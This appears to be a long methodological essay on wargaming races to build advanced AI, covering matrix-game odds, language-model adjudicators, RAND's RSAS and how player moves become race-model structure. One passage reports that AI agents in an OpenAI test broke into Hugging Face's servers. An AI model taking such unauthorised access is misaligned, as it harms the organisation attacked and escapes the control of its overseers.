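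| Elections disrupt American strategy | An election every two turns, decided by a dice roll that reflected events | What to do to win, and whether a new president kept old agreements |
| Global stability falls, typically from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by turn 4 | A stability score that unsolved problems and hostile actions reduce | Which problems to tackle and whether to be hostile |
| Somebody usually breaks a treaty | Cheating is easier if the treaty has weak verification | How much verification to build, and whether to cheat |

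The nationalisation finding matters most because the study builds on it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that China was generally more successful at coordinating safe development internally, largely because its companies were easier to nationalise. The designers were probably right to assume that Congress and the courts would resist a takeover, but the game cannot confirm that assumption. A conclusion about which country would develop AI more safely should not rest on the extra checks the rules place on a US takeover.

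The treaty finding has the same arithmetic as the safety dice. If four parties each keep a treaty 80% of the time and decide independently, at least one cheats in 59% of treaties. A modeller who knew only that somebody usually cheats might give every actor a strong tendency to cheat, even though most usually comply.

### Keeping the benefits of free adjudication

Rules written before play cover only the moves their designers expected. Turnitsa (2016), in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, says that free adjudication can handle situations the game's system wasn't designed for, but that it gives referees more work and more room for their opinions. In Intelligence Rising, facilitators could let teams merge or create new organisations, such as a joint safety body for the American AI industry. A fixed table of results would have had no entry for many of these actions.

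Written rules also need a source for their numbers. The Naval War College's Halsey Alfa programme, in which officers play out naval battles, takes the numbers in its tables from exercises and weapons tests, among other things. Nobody has comparable data on how a government would respond to a company about to build transformative AI. Any number for the chance of nationalisation would be a guess, so writing it into the rules would make sessions easier to compare but no more accurate. Rigid rules may also be hidden from the players, as they usually are in combat simulation software, according to opanalytics.ca.

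According to Downes-Martin, common methods of adjudication become unreliable when a game is about a new problem with little experience or data behind it. AI races are such a problem, so an expert's ruling under free adjudication deserves less trust than it would in a game about a familiar kind of battle.

If a game's log records players' proposals separately from the facilitator's rulings, an analyst can benefit from free adjudication without trusting every ruling. If a company asks its rival to hold its most dangerous system in a jointly guarded data centre, the proposal is evidence that the race model lacks a move, even if the facilitator rules that the plan fails. The ruling is evidence only of what the facilitator believes, so the analyst can keep the move and ask other people, including engineers and lawyers, what would happen next.

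The organisers can then turn a good free ruling into a written rule for later sessions. Intelligence Rising's designers did something similar when they added a mechanism for computing power after a player asked for a better way to represent it. The facilitator should still be able to overrule the new rule and record why, because each exception may point to a missing variable like the one for past thefts.

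Second rulings are practical in a game of this size. Four teams with up to two policy actions in each of five turns produce at most 40 actions, which another adjudicator could probably judge in an evening. Large military games are much harder to check. In one Naval War College game, players submitted an average of 683 orders per move, and the college's adjudicators typically have about two hours to resolve a move. For a game like that, an analyst could limit second rulings to the orders behind each main finding and a random sample of the rest, using the sample to estimate how often rulings change.

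## Matrix games and adjudication by argument

An analyst can recover an adjudicator's assumptions more easily when people have to state reasons before the ruling. In a matrix game, a player states an action and argues for its success, other players argue against it, and the arguments set the odds. The log then shows why people thought a theft or a treaty would work, as well as whether it did. (Game theorists also use "matrix game" for a game written as a payoff table, like one round of the Safe/Unsafe race. The two are unrelated.)

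### From cue words to crisis games

Chris Engle came up with matrix games in 1988. ShadowBox Training's *Matrix Games* describes him as a clinical social worker at Indiana University. According to *Kazhdyy Gorod*, a matrix game for beginners, he wanted rules that would let a player play as anything from one person to a whole country. He also wanted players to be able to bring in culture and beliefs, which number-based wargames left out. His original "matrix" was a set of cue words that helped players build arguments.

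The cue words fell out of use. Wargaming Miscellany's *28 years later* (2016), a memoir by an early British organiser, describes a 1991 game about the Peninsular War that used a pack of 54 cue cards. After a couple of turns the players no longer needed the cards, though they still needed the action, result and three reasons that made up the rest of Engle's structure. In *free engle matrix games*, Engle now uses "matrix" to mean the information in the scenario.

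The memoir also shows that these games can help a modeller find factors that a model built from troops and supplies would leave out. In a game about the siege of Khartoum, a player on the Sudanese side drew on Irish politics, arguing that a failed Home Rule Bill had brought down the British government and that the new government had ordered its troops out of Sudan. The British players defeated the argument, but doing so used up their own arguments for that turn.

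Professionals took up the method as their games moved beyond combat. Curry (2020) says in *The Utility of Narrative Matrix Games* that traditional wargame models struggled to represent national will, social media, economics and the laws of war. Tom Mouat, a British army officer who has run matrix games since 1988, adapted the rules for defence and government players, mainly by changing how the rules set the odds. Universities use the method too. George Mason University's *GAME RULES Kaliningrad 2018* (2018) gives players personal goals as well as team goals, so allies can disagree. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that designers most often choose a matrix game when a tabletop exercise needs structured rules for adjudication.

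### One turn, step by step

Suppose one team plays a government that wants a rival laboratory's research. Its turn could go like this:

1. **Action.** "Our intelligence service copies the laboratory's notes on how it trained its newest model."
2. **Intended effect.** "Our own laboratory catches up by six months."
3. **Reasons for.** One of the laboratory's engineers agreed last turn to work for the service. The laboratory has doubled its staff and checks newcomers badly. The notes would fit on a memory card.
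4. **Reasons against.** The laboratory keeps its most sensitive work on an isolated network. The notes also leave out know-how that only its staff have.
5. **Odds.** Three reasons for and two against leave one net argument in favour. An action with no net argument succeeds on a total of 7 or more with two dice, so this one needs 6 or more.
6. **Roll.** The dice show 4 and 3, and the theft succeeds.
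7. **New fact.** The government has the notes, and this remains true until a later argument changes it.

The team can cite the engineer only because an earlier argument established that he was a spy. *Practical Advice on Matrix Games* (Mouat, 2020) distinguishes established facts like this one from reasonable assumptions, such as that a large laboratory has some security staff. If the roll had failed, the objection that the notes were on the isolated network would have explained why.

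Each team normally gets one action a turn, so its choice shows what it considers most urgent. The person playing a rival decides whether that rival agrees to something, so players do not roll for it. A modeller interested in treaties should therefore have someone record the negotiations between turns, including why any failed.

### How much is one argument worth?

Two dice can land in 36 ways, and 21 of them total 7 or more, so an action with no net argument has a 58% chance of succeeding. One net argument in favour raises this to 72% (26 in 36), and one against lowers it to 42% (15 in 36).

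Nothing about spies or isolated networks determines the size of these steps. The first argument in favour adds 14 percentage points because five of the 36 combinations total exactly 6. Other dice give the same argument a different value:

| Net arguments | Two dice, 7 or more | Three dice, 11 or more | One twenty-sided die, 11 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against | 28% | 26% | 40% |
| 1 against | 42% | 38% | 45% |
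| None | 58% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 for | 72% | 63% | 55% |
| 2 for | 83% | 74% | 60% |
| 3 for | 92% | 84% | 65% |

With three net arguments, the theft is close to certain under one rule and only a little better than even under another. Designers can misjudge these odds. *Kazhdyy Gorod* gives the chance of meeting a target of 10 with three dice as 50%, but it is 62.5%.

The two-dice rule contains a formal model. With no net argument, the ratio of successes to failures is 21 to 15, or 1.4. One argument in favour raises it to 2.6 and a second raises it to 5, so each argument roughly doubles the ratio. This would be statistically correct if the arguments were independent and each were twice as likely to hold for a theft that will succeed as for one that will fail, but real arguments rarely meet either condition.

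The starting probability of success is just as arbitrary. Stealing a laboratory's research and holding a press conference both begin at 58%. Mouat calls the 8 points above 50% a "narrative bias" and likes it because it keeps the story moving. He also thinks a sensible action should succeed automatically if nobody objects. Both rules suit a game that has to finish in an afternoon, but they make bold actions succeed more often than a modeller should assume.

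### Four ways to set the odds

Counting arguments is only one method. Mouat describes several others, including these three:

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting arguments | Each accepted reason changes the dice score by one | Players say the same thing twice |
| Umpire's judgement | One person hears the arguments and decides | The umpire's beliefs, and persuasive speakers |
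| Players' estimates | Everyone picks a probability and the group takes the middle one | Beliefs that the players share |
| Voting | Everyone says whether the action succeeds | Rank, and players voting for themselves |

Counting reasons requires someone to judge what counts as a separate reason. "The laboratory checks newcomers badly" and "the laboratory has a poor security culture" may be the same fact, and counting both would raise the theft's chance of success from 72% to 83%. Mouat says players quite often restate reasons that have already been accepted. The facilitator can merge duplicates, or count a compelling reason twice. In the worked example in *Kazhdyy Gorod*, a police chief gives four reasons why his officers can disperse a protest, and the facilitator treats two objections as worth only one, which raises the police's chance of success from 83% to 92%.

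An umpire can let one fatal objection outweigh five minor reasons, which simple counting can't do. But an eloquent team then needs to persuade only one person. The umpire's own beliefs also affect the odds, as in any free adjudication. The memoir's author said that proper historical arguments tend to win, and a reader asked whether "proper" meant the most popular version of events or the umpire's. That question is harder to answer for an AI race because there is no history to consult.

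Mouat now prefers players' estimates for analytical games. After the arguments, everyone chooses a card showing a probability, without discussion, then all reveal them at once. The group uses the median or the most common answer. Rank matters less because junior players have to choose before they see a general's estimate. Eloquence still matters because everyone has heard the same speech. An organiser could check its influence by rewriting the arguments in plain sentences and asking people who were not in the room for their estimates.

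Shared beliefs are harder to remove. Mouat justifies the method with research on the wisdom of crowds, an effect that requires people to think independently and know different things. If ten AI policy researchers have read the same report on laboratory security and it contains an error, they may all repeat it even if they choose their cards separately.

Voting shows how many players expect an action to succeed, not how likely they think success is. If all ten players think the theft has a 60% chance, all ten may vote that it succeeds, and the result won't reflect their doubts. Mouat suggests that senior people vote last, and that players sometimes not vote on their own actions. He also likes to offer a "not sure" option. A close vote with few unsure players suggests a divisive result that could provoke a backlash later in the game. This could help players judge whether a treaty would split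 public opinion, but it is weak evidence of whether a spy can get past a laboratory's security.

### What a modeller can take from the arguments

The modeller can draw a possible cause from each reason the players give. If players think fast hiring makes a laboratory easier to rob, the modeller can make theft more likely as a company grows, which might give the leading company a reason to grow more slowly. The modeller can also add a condition based on the objection about know-how, so that stolen notes help only a team that could nearly have done the work itself. Rejected arguments can be used in the same way. However, players make all these arguments to win a ruling, and a team may hide its real motive behind a more presentable one.

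Disagreement can show where a move needs to be split into steps. Suppose five players estimate the theft's chances at 30%, 30%, 40%, 80% and 80%. The median is 40%, but the estimates fall into two groups. When asked, the optimists say they were judging whether the spy could copy the notes, while the others were judging whether the notes would save six months. The model needs a separate step for each question. If copying has an 80% chance of success and the copied notes then have a 40% chance of being useful, the whole plan has a 32% chance of working.

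None of these percentages is calibrated. A person's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance actually happen. A game log can't test calibration, because dice decide the outcomes. If 72% of the thefts that needed 6 or more succeeded, that shows only that the dice were fair. A modeller who wants to include a probability of theft needs evidence from outside the game, such as tests in which a laboratory hires people to try to steal from it.

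### Language models as adjudicators

Arguments are text, so a language model can read them and set the odds. Epstein's October 2026 preprint, the source of the earlier figures on how often adjudicators contradict themselves, reports a test of this in a matrix-style exercise. The exercise covered the aftermath of a July 2026 attack in which AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Seven roles, including the laboratory, a regulator and the investigators, acted over six monthly turns.

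Epstein's wider purpose was to apply wargamers' methods to AI evaluation, where a language model often marks work that has no single correct answer. Every action came with the player's estimate of its chance of success and with reasons for and against. Under the rulebook, an action with a claimed chance of 60% needed a roll of 9 or more on a twenty-sided die. Each net reason in favour added one to the roll, up to three. Two models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruled individually and were also part of the panel of four.

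The rulebook seems to count players' reasons twice. It adds bonuses for reasons and resources to the chance of success a player claims, but the player has presumably already considered the reasons when making that claim. The bonuses raised the average chance from 58.5% to 74.3%. The language models also gave higher chances than the players claimed. Without correct answers to compare against, nobody can tell whether the players were too modest or the adjudicators too lenient.

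Epstein told both models to start from the rulebook and adjust it where the arguments justified doing so. Gemini kept the rulebook's target on 93% of actions, and Opus on only 16%. Yet Opus changed fewer outcomes when it ruled again, which suggests that an adjudicator can depart from the rules often and still be consistent.

Two of the results matter for any panel, whether of people or models. First, no panel member used the option to say it was not sure in any of 1,511 rulings, so Mouat's method for spotting doubtful results flagged none. Second, taking the median target and the median bonus separately gave a different answer from taking the median probability on 307 of the 378 actions. Judges can set different targets and bonuses for the same probability. For example, one judge set a target of 11 with a bonus of 3 and another set a target of 17 with a bonus of 9, which both mean a 65% chance.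 A facilitator should therefore ask each panel member for a probability.

The number of rulings behind a conclusion seemed to matter more than which model made them. The finding that the actors adopted a condition on releasing future agents rested on 190 rulings. It appeared in all nine games in every adjudicator's first run, and in eight of the nine in one repeat run. Epstein recommends that evaluators publish the number of rulings behind each conclusion, the method of ruling, and how often the judge changes its rulings.

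No human adjudicators ruled on the same actions, and all nine games used one scenario. The repeat rulings came six weeks after the first, so changes in the models may have caused some of the differences. Epstein has not yet tested whether the results apply to ordinary grading of AI work.

Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, gave the adjudicator more freedom. In their program, Snow Globe, language models can play the leaders, and a language model adjudicator combines the leaders' plans into a story about what happens next. When they added the instruction "Include unexpected consequences", the adjudicator supplied events that no leader had chosen, much as the Committee on Nature did in RAND's political game. Its most common faults were repeating itself from turn to turn and inventing plans that the players had not made. The second fault is serious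 for a modeller, because the adjudicator's idea would appear in the log as a player's.

Hogan and Brennen tested the program on a crisis between two fictional countries, running each combination of leaders 20 times. War broke out once when both leaders were peaceful, 4 times when one was aggressive, and 14 times when both were. The difference between one war and four could easily be chance. The rise to 14 shows that the leaders' instructions affected the story, but the aggressive leaders were explicitly instructed that starting a war was acceptable. The test did not compare the adjudicator's rulings with a human umpire's.

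Research on AI judges in other settings suggests further problems. Epstein's review cites Zheng and colleagues, who found in 2023 that GPT-4 judges agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, but that AI judges can favour longer answers, their own answers, and answers in a particular position. In a matrix game, these biases could reward a team for padding its case, speaking first, or writing its arguments with the same language model that adjudicates. An organiser can test for them before a session by giving the model short and padded versions of the same argument, reversing the order of the two sides, and having a different model reword the text. If the odds change more in these tests than when the model rules again on identical text, a person should set the odds for that game.

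## Putting a computer race model inside the game

A race model can also do part of the adjudicator's work. In a hybrid game, people choose the moves, the race model (the engine) updates each team's capability, resources and risk, and a human referee handles moves the engine can't represent. The engine gives the same odds for the same move every time, which people and language models often don't, and an analyst can read its assumptions in the code. But it covers only the moves its author thought of, so the game's results depend heavily on how the referee handles the others.

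### One turn

1. The engine sends each team a report on its own progress and on whatever it may know about its rivals.
2. Each team writes its move in its own words and gives a reason.
3. The referee translates the moves into the engine's inputs, setting aside any that have no input.
4. The engine calculates the new state.
5. The referee rules on the moves set aside and enters their effects by hand.
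6. The program saves the old and new states, the players' wording, the translations and the rulings.

Step 3 takes more judgement than it seems to. Suppose a company decides to postpone its next release by a month but keep training at full speed. An engine built on the Safe/Unsafe race accepts only "Safe" or "Unsafe", so the referee has to pick one, and the output will look as if the players had chosen it. The translation is therefore also a ruling, and the log should record the players' own words beside it.

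### The RAND Strategy Assessment System

Long before he proposed the model–game–model cycle, Paul Davis directed a much larger attempt to combine games and models. In 1979 the US Defense Department, unhappy with shallow analysis of nuclear strategy, asked for a method that combined the strengths of both. In 1980 RAND began work on what became the RAND Strategy Assessment System (RSAS). *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center* (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983) explains that RAND chose to automate the players because human games took too long, and because players lost interest after a few repetitions and disliked working under many constraints.

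| In a traditional game | In the RSAS | What the program did |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet team | Red Agent | Chose and adjusted Soviet war plans |
| American team | Blue Agent | Did the same for the United States |
| Umpires acting for other countries | Scenario Agent | Decided whether they offered bases, asked for help or sent forces |
| Umpires resolving battles | Force Agent | Tracked forces worldwide and calculated combat results |
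| Record keeper | Systems Monitor | Kept the records and worked out whose move it was |

*Rand's Experience in Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Military-Political War Gaming* (Davis, 1984) describes how the Red Agent chose its moves. The agent always followed a war plan and skipped its move if the plan was working. Otherwise it picked a new plan and usually tested it in a small simulated game, using Red's assumptions about Blue, other countries and combat. If the plan succeeded in the test, the agent adopted it. Those assumptions could be wrong, so Red could make the kind of mistake a real government might make.

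Experts disagreed about how Soviet leaders would behave, so RAND planned several versions of the Red Agent ("Ivan 1", "Ivan 2" and so on) and several American "Sams". People could also replace an agent. For example, a human Blue team could play against the Red Agent while the other programs supplied the allies' decisions and the results of battles. The organiser of an AI race game could do the same, giving a human team a programmed rival that copies the team's last move in one session and one that always plays Unsafe in the next. Unlike two human teams, these rivals would differ only in their strategy.

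RAND's early experiments followed a war from a Soviet invasion of Southwest Asia through fighting in Europe to a nuclear exchange between the superpowers. By 1992, the system supported assessments of the military balance, studies of possible conflicts and military training (Bennett, Fox and colleagues, 1992, *RSAS 4.6 Summary*). *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents* (Davis, 1989) gives two examples of its value. Writing precise rules for flexible response, NATO's doctrine of graduated escalation, could change analysts' basic views about escalation. Varying the Soviet strategy for an attack in central Europe showed how much that strategy mattered, whereas most combat simulations hid it in their databases.

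The builders also learned that an analyst who wanted to reproduce an official planning scenario had to find assumptions that would generate it, so some people called the system an "assumptions trap". This requirement would be useful in AI policy, where someone who expects the leading company to stay ahead would have to say which assumptions keep it there.

Good rules were harder to find. In 1984 the automated game ran from start to finish, but Davis said it had far too few war plans and top-level decision rules. Nobody had fought a nuclear war, so there were no experts to copy, and modellers of AI races have the same problem. The first Red Agent, shown in 1981, was essentially a black box because it compared the current situation with stored ones on fifteen dimensions and copied the action attached to the nearest match. Later versions used rules that people could read and a computer could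 run, according to Schwabe's *Knowledge engineering for Rand Strategy Assessment Center military command level models* (1985). This helped only partly, and Davis complained that colleagues were attached to languages that were clear line by line but "opaque as a whole".

For subjects such as unconventional warfare, where RAND often had no model of cause and effect, it used "scripted models" that prescribed a result based on history, expert judgement or games with human teams. Davis and Winnefeld preferred these to complex models that were known to give silly answers. An AI race engine could treat nationalisation this way, provided it labels the result as scripted in the log so that nobody thinks it was calculated.

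### When the follower tries to steal

For example, the engine could be the Safe/Unsafe race with a maximum risk of 0.9. After five rounds the leader has played Unsafe twice and stands at 6 steps, while the follower has always played Safe and stands at 5. In the next two rounds the leader plays Safe, moving to 7 and then 8, while the follower plays Unsafe, moving to 6.5 and then 8. Both have now played Unsafe in two of seven rounds, so they also have the same setback risk, about 0.26, and the referee has not had to do anything.

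In round eight, the follower's team proposes to steal the other company's newest training method. The engine has no variable for theft, so the referee can refuse the move, count it as extra progress, or suspend the engine and decide the result without it. The table shows what happens if both companies otherwise play Safe, the theft succeeds whenever the referee allows it, and the race ends after this round.

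| Referee's response | Steps (thief, victim) | Thief's setback risk | Thief's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 9, 9 | 0.23 | 46.5 |
| Add half a step | 9.5, 9 | 0.23 | 85.3 |
| Enter the theft as an Unsafe round | 9.5, 9 | 0.34 | 73.8 |
| Suspend the engine | Referee decides | Referee decides | Referee decides |

Refusing keeps the session comparable with the original model. But the engine will record an ordinary Safe round, so the analyst will miss what may be the session's most useful event unless someone writes down the attempt.

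The half step gained from a theft breaks the tie and wins the whole prize. A tenth of a step would do the same, so the important assumption is that theft can put the thief ahead at all. Copying everything a rival has would normally bring a company level with it, and these two are already level. The bonus makes sense only if the companies know different things, which a single number for progress can't represent.

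The translation also breaks the race's link between speed and risk. Normally, a company gains an extra half-step only by playing Unsafe, which raises its setback risk. If the referee simply adds the half-step, the theft adds no setback risk. Entering the theft as an Unsafe round adds the risk but also changes what both companies earn in that round. Neither method passes on the flaws in the victim's technology or gives the victim a reason to retaliate.

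If the engine is suspended, the referee can rule on all of this, including whether the victim finds out. The referee must convert the result back into steps, Unsafe rounds and earnings before the engine can restart. Those numbers can't represent a grudge, so it remains only in the players' memories and the referee's notes.

The best response to a move the model lacks, such as theft, depends on the session's purpose. If the session tests whether players copy their rival's last choice, the organisers should exclude theft and say so before play. If they are looking for missing moves, the referee should rule by hand. Translating the move into the model's terms is safest when a rough guess at its effect would change little, which is rare when half a step can decide the race. If theft keeps coming up, the organisers should probably add it to the model permanently.

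### What players may see and dispute

A player who sees the engine's formulas can work out that a half-step lead is enough and choose moves that exploit the formula, which real executives don't have. But players who never see the rules can't tell the organisers which ones are wrong. A reasonable compromise is to show each team during play only what its role would know, then show everyone the rules and ask what they would have done differently.

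The RSAS could give Red and Blue different beliefs about combat, incomplete information about each other's forces and delayed intelligence. A race engine could similarly use one true value for the maximum risk and give each team its own estimate. The referee would see the true value and, ideally, an explanation of every result. In *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games*, Davis, Bankes and Kahan (1986) set out to build transparent decision models that produced explanations of their decisions.

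Players should have a way to dispute a result, because a security engineer in the room may know that it is absurd. But losing teams have more reason to object than winning ones, so the organisers can ask every team to write down the result it expects before the engine runs. An objection from a team that the result favours is particularly informative. The referee can limit disputes to a few minutes and leave longer arguments for the discussion after the game.

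How often the engine reports to the players can change the race. In the example above, a report after every round would show the leader at 7 steps and the follower at 6.5, so the leader could respond. With a report every two rounds, the leader would learn of the follower's first Unsafe choice only after losing its whole lead. The order of moves in the RSAS depended on events. An AI game could likewise update whenever a company releases a product or discovers a theft, though the other teams could infer from an unscheduled update that something had happened.

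### Reading the override log

In an override, a person replaces or changes the engine's result. RSAS analysts could step in at any move to fix glitches, overrule an agent or supply information the models lacked. An override log can use the same three categories, because each calls for a different repair. A glitch needs a programmer, an overruled result suggests a faulty rule, and missing information suggests a gap in the model's structure. Each entry should give the state beforehand, the players' words, the engine's result (if any), the referee's replacement and the reason.

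In *Analysis, Analysis Practices, and Implications for Modeling and Simulation*, Davis and Henninger (2007) recommend also recording players' reasoning, since it contains the "germs" of later models. They say the strengths of human gaming led the designers of JICM, a large military simulation, to include "soft factors".

Suppose players make 40 moves and the referee overrides the engine on 12 of them. If nine of the 12 involve theft, adding a theft move to the model might prevent most of the overrides. If each of the 12 involves a different subject, the model is probably too narrow for the question, and the organisers might do better with free adjudication. Either way, the referee has decided much of what happened, so the analyst should not present the ending as the model's result.

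A low override rate is harder to interpret. Davis and Winnefeld report that analysts usually needed to intervene little, but people who build a system also learn which requests it can handle. Players may stop proposing moves that the engine can't handle, and a referee who classifies every proposal as "Safe" or "Unsafe", however poor the fit, will record no overrides. The referee should therefore count doubtful translations separately in the log. The RSAS's agents also warned the user when only very general guidance covered a situation, and a race engine could give a similar warning whenever the state falls outside the range its modeller had considered.

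The number of overrides is also a poor measure of their importance. One override that breaks a tie can matter more than ten that slightly change a company's earnings. To find out how much an override mattered, the analyst can replay the log with the engine's original result, for as long as the players' recorded moves still apply.

### AI games with a computational core

A game can run on a computer without having a formal race model inside it. Contrary Research's game has six rounds, each covering about six months. In each round, teams secretly type one to three actions, and a language model resolves them, updates the world state and narrates what happened. If a team puts $15 billion into chip factories, the language model determines how much that helps. An analyst still has to recover the transition rule from the language model's rulings, as with a human facilitator.

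*agi multi agent alignment simulation*, a proof of concept, is closer to the RSAS. It represents the United States and China as agents with compute, capital and influence, and describes each agent's temperament with scales such as risk tolerance and time horizon. These scales serve a similar purpose to RAND's checklists of traits such as adventurousness, which kept each Ivan consistent. The agents play both countries, so the program would become a hybrid game if people played one country instead.

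RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a game about when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's progress, and how beliefs about AI timelines affect their willingness to take risks. To support this game, the Safe/Unsafe engine would need an input for sabotage and a way to separate the actual pace of progress from each side's forecast of it. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about how artificial general intelligence might change relations between states, including while leaders face cultural and economic challenges. A referee would probably have to handle much more of Tsunami by hand than of Breakwater.

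An engine for any of these games would need frequent maintenance. Axios reported in 2025 that AI was changing too fast for Intelligence Rising's makers to keep up. A facilitator can account for recent news in a ruling, but somebody has to revise an engine's numbers and retest them.

### Why the game can't confirm its engine

In the worked example, the follower caught up because the engine makes Unsafe rounds faster. Even 50 sessions with the same result wouldn't be evidence that real companies gain speed by skipping precautions, because a game run on a model can't independently confirm that model's dynamics. The game is useful for showing how people choose when they face those dynamics, though even their choices may depend on what the engine rewards.

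The RSAS could have produced a less obvious version of this circularity. RAND's experts developed the agents' war plans partly through games with human teams. If officers later played against the Red Agent and found it realistic, they might only have been recognising ideas they shared with those experts. Davis and Winnefeld accepted that the agents could be no better than their programmed rules.

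Organisers can at least find out which choices depend on a particular rule by running some sessions on a different engine. For example, a setback could ruin only the company that took the risks in one version, and both companies in the other. If followers play Unsafe about equally often in the two versions, their behaviour probably doesn't depend much on that rule.

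## Turning players' moves into model structure

A modeller with a game log has to decide which moves belong in the race model and how to represent them, and a fixed procedure makes those decisions easier to defend. For example, if the log records that China bribed an engineer at an American company, the modeller could add a bribery move, add a general theft move, lower a number that represents the American lead, or leave the model unchanged.

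### From a log entry to a change in the model

The modeller first codes each move by recording who acted, for what purpose, against whom, when, and what each side knew. In one example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, China and Tencent learn that Alphabet is pursuing the most advanced AI. They launch a joint cyber operation to halt the project or position themselves to steal the result. The actor, target and timing are clear, but the operation has two purposes, so a coder should record both.

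Purpose is often the hardest field to fill in. In Intelligence Rising, some states attacked because the leading company was neglecting safety. Others attacked leaders whose safety work was strong, because they feared that an adversary's dominance and values would become permanent. By taking more care, a leader can reassure a rival that fears an accident, but not one that fears domination. Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of advanced AI or to deny them to rivals, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. These purposes also need separate codes, since a state that wants the technology for itself has a reason to leave it intact.

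Next, the modeller groups moves that would change the same parts of the model in the same way. Hacking a server and bribing an engineer can usually both count as theft. Sabotage is harder to group. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder of escalation that includes cyberattacks, poisoning a rival's model, and destroying its data centres or chip supply chains. All of these can slow a rival. But nobody can hide the destruction of a data centre, and a rival might unknowingly deploy a poisoned model, so a formal model that includes retaliation or accidents should treat these two kinds of sabotage separately.

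The modeller then tries to write each group of moves in the existing model's terms. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, one number represents the gap in capability between two states, so a modeller could represent a successful theft by shrinking the gap. This is enough to study how the states behave after a theft. But the states can choose only whether to race or pause, so neither can decide to steal, and the leader can't decide to protect itself. To find out whether the threat of theft would slow the leader down, the modeller has to make theft a choice.

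If a player makes a move that the model can't represent, the modeler needs to add at least one of five things: an actor, an action, a state variable (something the model tracks from one move to the next), an information rule (who learns what, and when) or an objective. A new plan that only uses existing moves, such as copying a rival's last choice, doesn't require any of these, and experiments are better at finding such plans.

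Adding an actor to a race model can mean splitting an existing one, because a model with one decision-maker per company can't represent an employee who fears the company's success. *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (2025) analyses contests in which some members of a group would be worse off if their own group won. If sabotage is effective enough and one of these members has enough to lose, every equilibrium in which players don't randomize includes some sabotage.

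### Three tests for a new move

A move should pass three tests before it enters the model:

1. A real company or state could make it.
2. It appears in games run by other facilitators, or there is a reason to expect it that doesn't come from the game.
3. Including it changes some actor's best choice, for plausible values of the parameters.

The first test applies to a particular version of a move. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites precedents for sabotage, including American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied operations against Nazi Germany's. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Both claims can be true, so a modeller might include sabotage that delays one project but leave out an attack that ends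 a rival's whole programme.

Agreement among Intelligence Rising's three facilitators isn't enough to pass the second test, because they did not work independently. An attack by the losing side passes because the standard theory of preventive war, which doesn't depend on the game, also gives a reason for it. In that theory, which *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) builds on, a declining power attacks to prevent a shift in power unless war would do it too much harm.

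The modeller applies the third test by solving the model with and without the move. None of the tests depends on how often players made the move. Nationalisation in China was fairly common in Intelligence Rising, but the Chinese government and company usually acted as one team anyway. If they already want the same things, a takeover pools their resources without changing anyone's aims, and a model that treats them as one actor loses little. A complete American takeover was rarer but is more likely to pass. American companies often acted without their government's knowledge, so a takeover could change who decides whether to deploy, and for what reasons.

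A move can also be rare because the threat of it works. If leaders slow down whenever a rival could attack, the log will contain no attacks, but removing the option to attack from the model would make its leaders speed up.

### Four moves from Intelligence Rising

| Move | What the model needs | Whose best choice might change |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of research | A theft action, and separate state variables for cyber strength and research | The leader's, because a lead it can't protect is worth less |
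| Secret work after a treaty | Choices to sign, inspect and cheat, and a rule that rivals see only public progress | Any party's, because it may refuse a treaty it can't check |
| Nationalisation | A government with its own objective, and a state variable for who controls deployment | The company's, because it may hide advances from its government |
| Attack by the side about to lose | An attack action, and a rule for when the follower learns what the leader is doing | The leader's, because it may slow down or hide |

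Cyber strength and research need separate variables because theft was most often decisive when one side led in cyber power and the other in research. Teams sometimes pooled their defences and still lost their secrets. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a thief can wipe out much of a leader's advantage without taking the whole model, but also that AI may help developers block such attacks. Because the size of the loss is uncertain, the modeller should try a wide range for the share of a lead that one theft removes.

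A modeller could represent secret work with an information rule from Fudenberg and Koh. In one version of their model, new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time and create neither profit nor risk until the firm deploys them. This rule suits a company that hides a finished product from competitors. A treaty on dangerous research needs a different rule, because a hidden system might be stolen or escape before anyone deploys it. How long capabilities stay hidden should also depend on how much verification the parties agreed to earlier. Secret work needs support from other games to pass the second test, because a facilitator who privately asks each party whether it will comply may give players the idea of cheating.

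"Nationalisation" covered several arrangements. In American public–private partnerships, the company often kept the final say over deployment while the government supplied military protection. Coding these partnerships as takeovers would give the government control over deployment that it didn't have in those games.

### When the follower attacks

Suppose a follower will lose 10 if its rival deploys. If it attacks, it loses 4 for certain but prevents the deployment with probability *q*. It still loses the 10 if the attack fails, so its average loss from attacking is 4 + 10(1 − *q*). Attacking is better than doing nothing when *q* exceeds 0.4, which is the certain loss from attacking divided by the loss the attack could prevent.

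Now let the leader choose its speed. Fast deployment is worth 10 to the leader and costs the follower 10. Slow deployment gives the follower time to adapt, so it is worth only 6 to the leader and costs the follower 3. An attack does 5 points of damage to the leader whether or not it succeeds, and a successful one also removes the value of deployment. With these invented numbers and *q* = 0.6, the average payoffs are:

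| Leader's speed | Follower holds back (leader, follower) | Follower attacks (leader, follower) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10, −10 | −1, −8 |
| Slow | 6, −3 | −2.6, −5.2 |

Backward induction means solving a game from its last decision to its first. The follower decides last. If the leader went fast, the follower attacks, because losing 8 is better than losing 10. If the leader went slowly, the follower holds back, because it would lose at least 4 by attacking and loses only 3 otherwise. The leader can foresee both responses, so it expects −1 from going fast and 6 from going slowly, and it goes slowly. If *q* were 0.3, the follower would never attack and the leader would go fast. In a model without attacks, the leader goes fast whatever *q* is.

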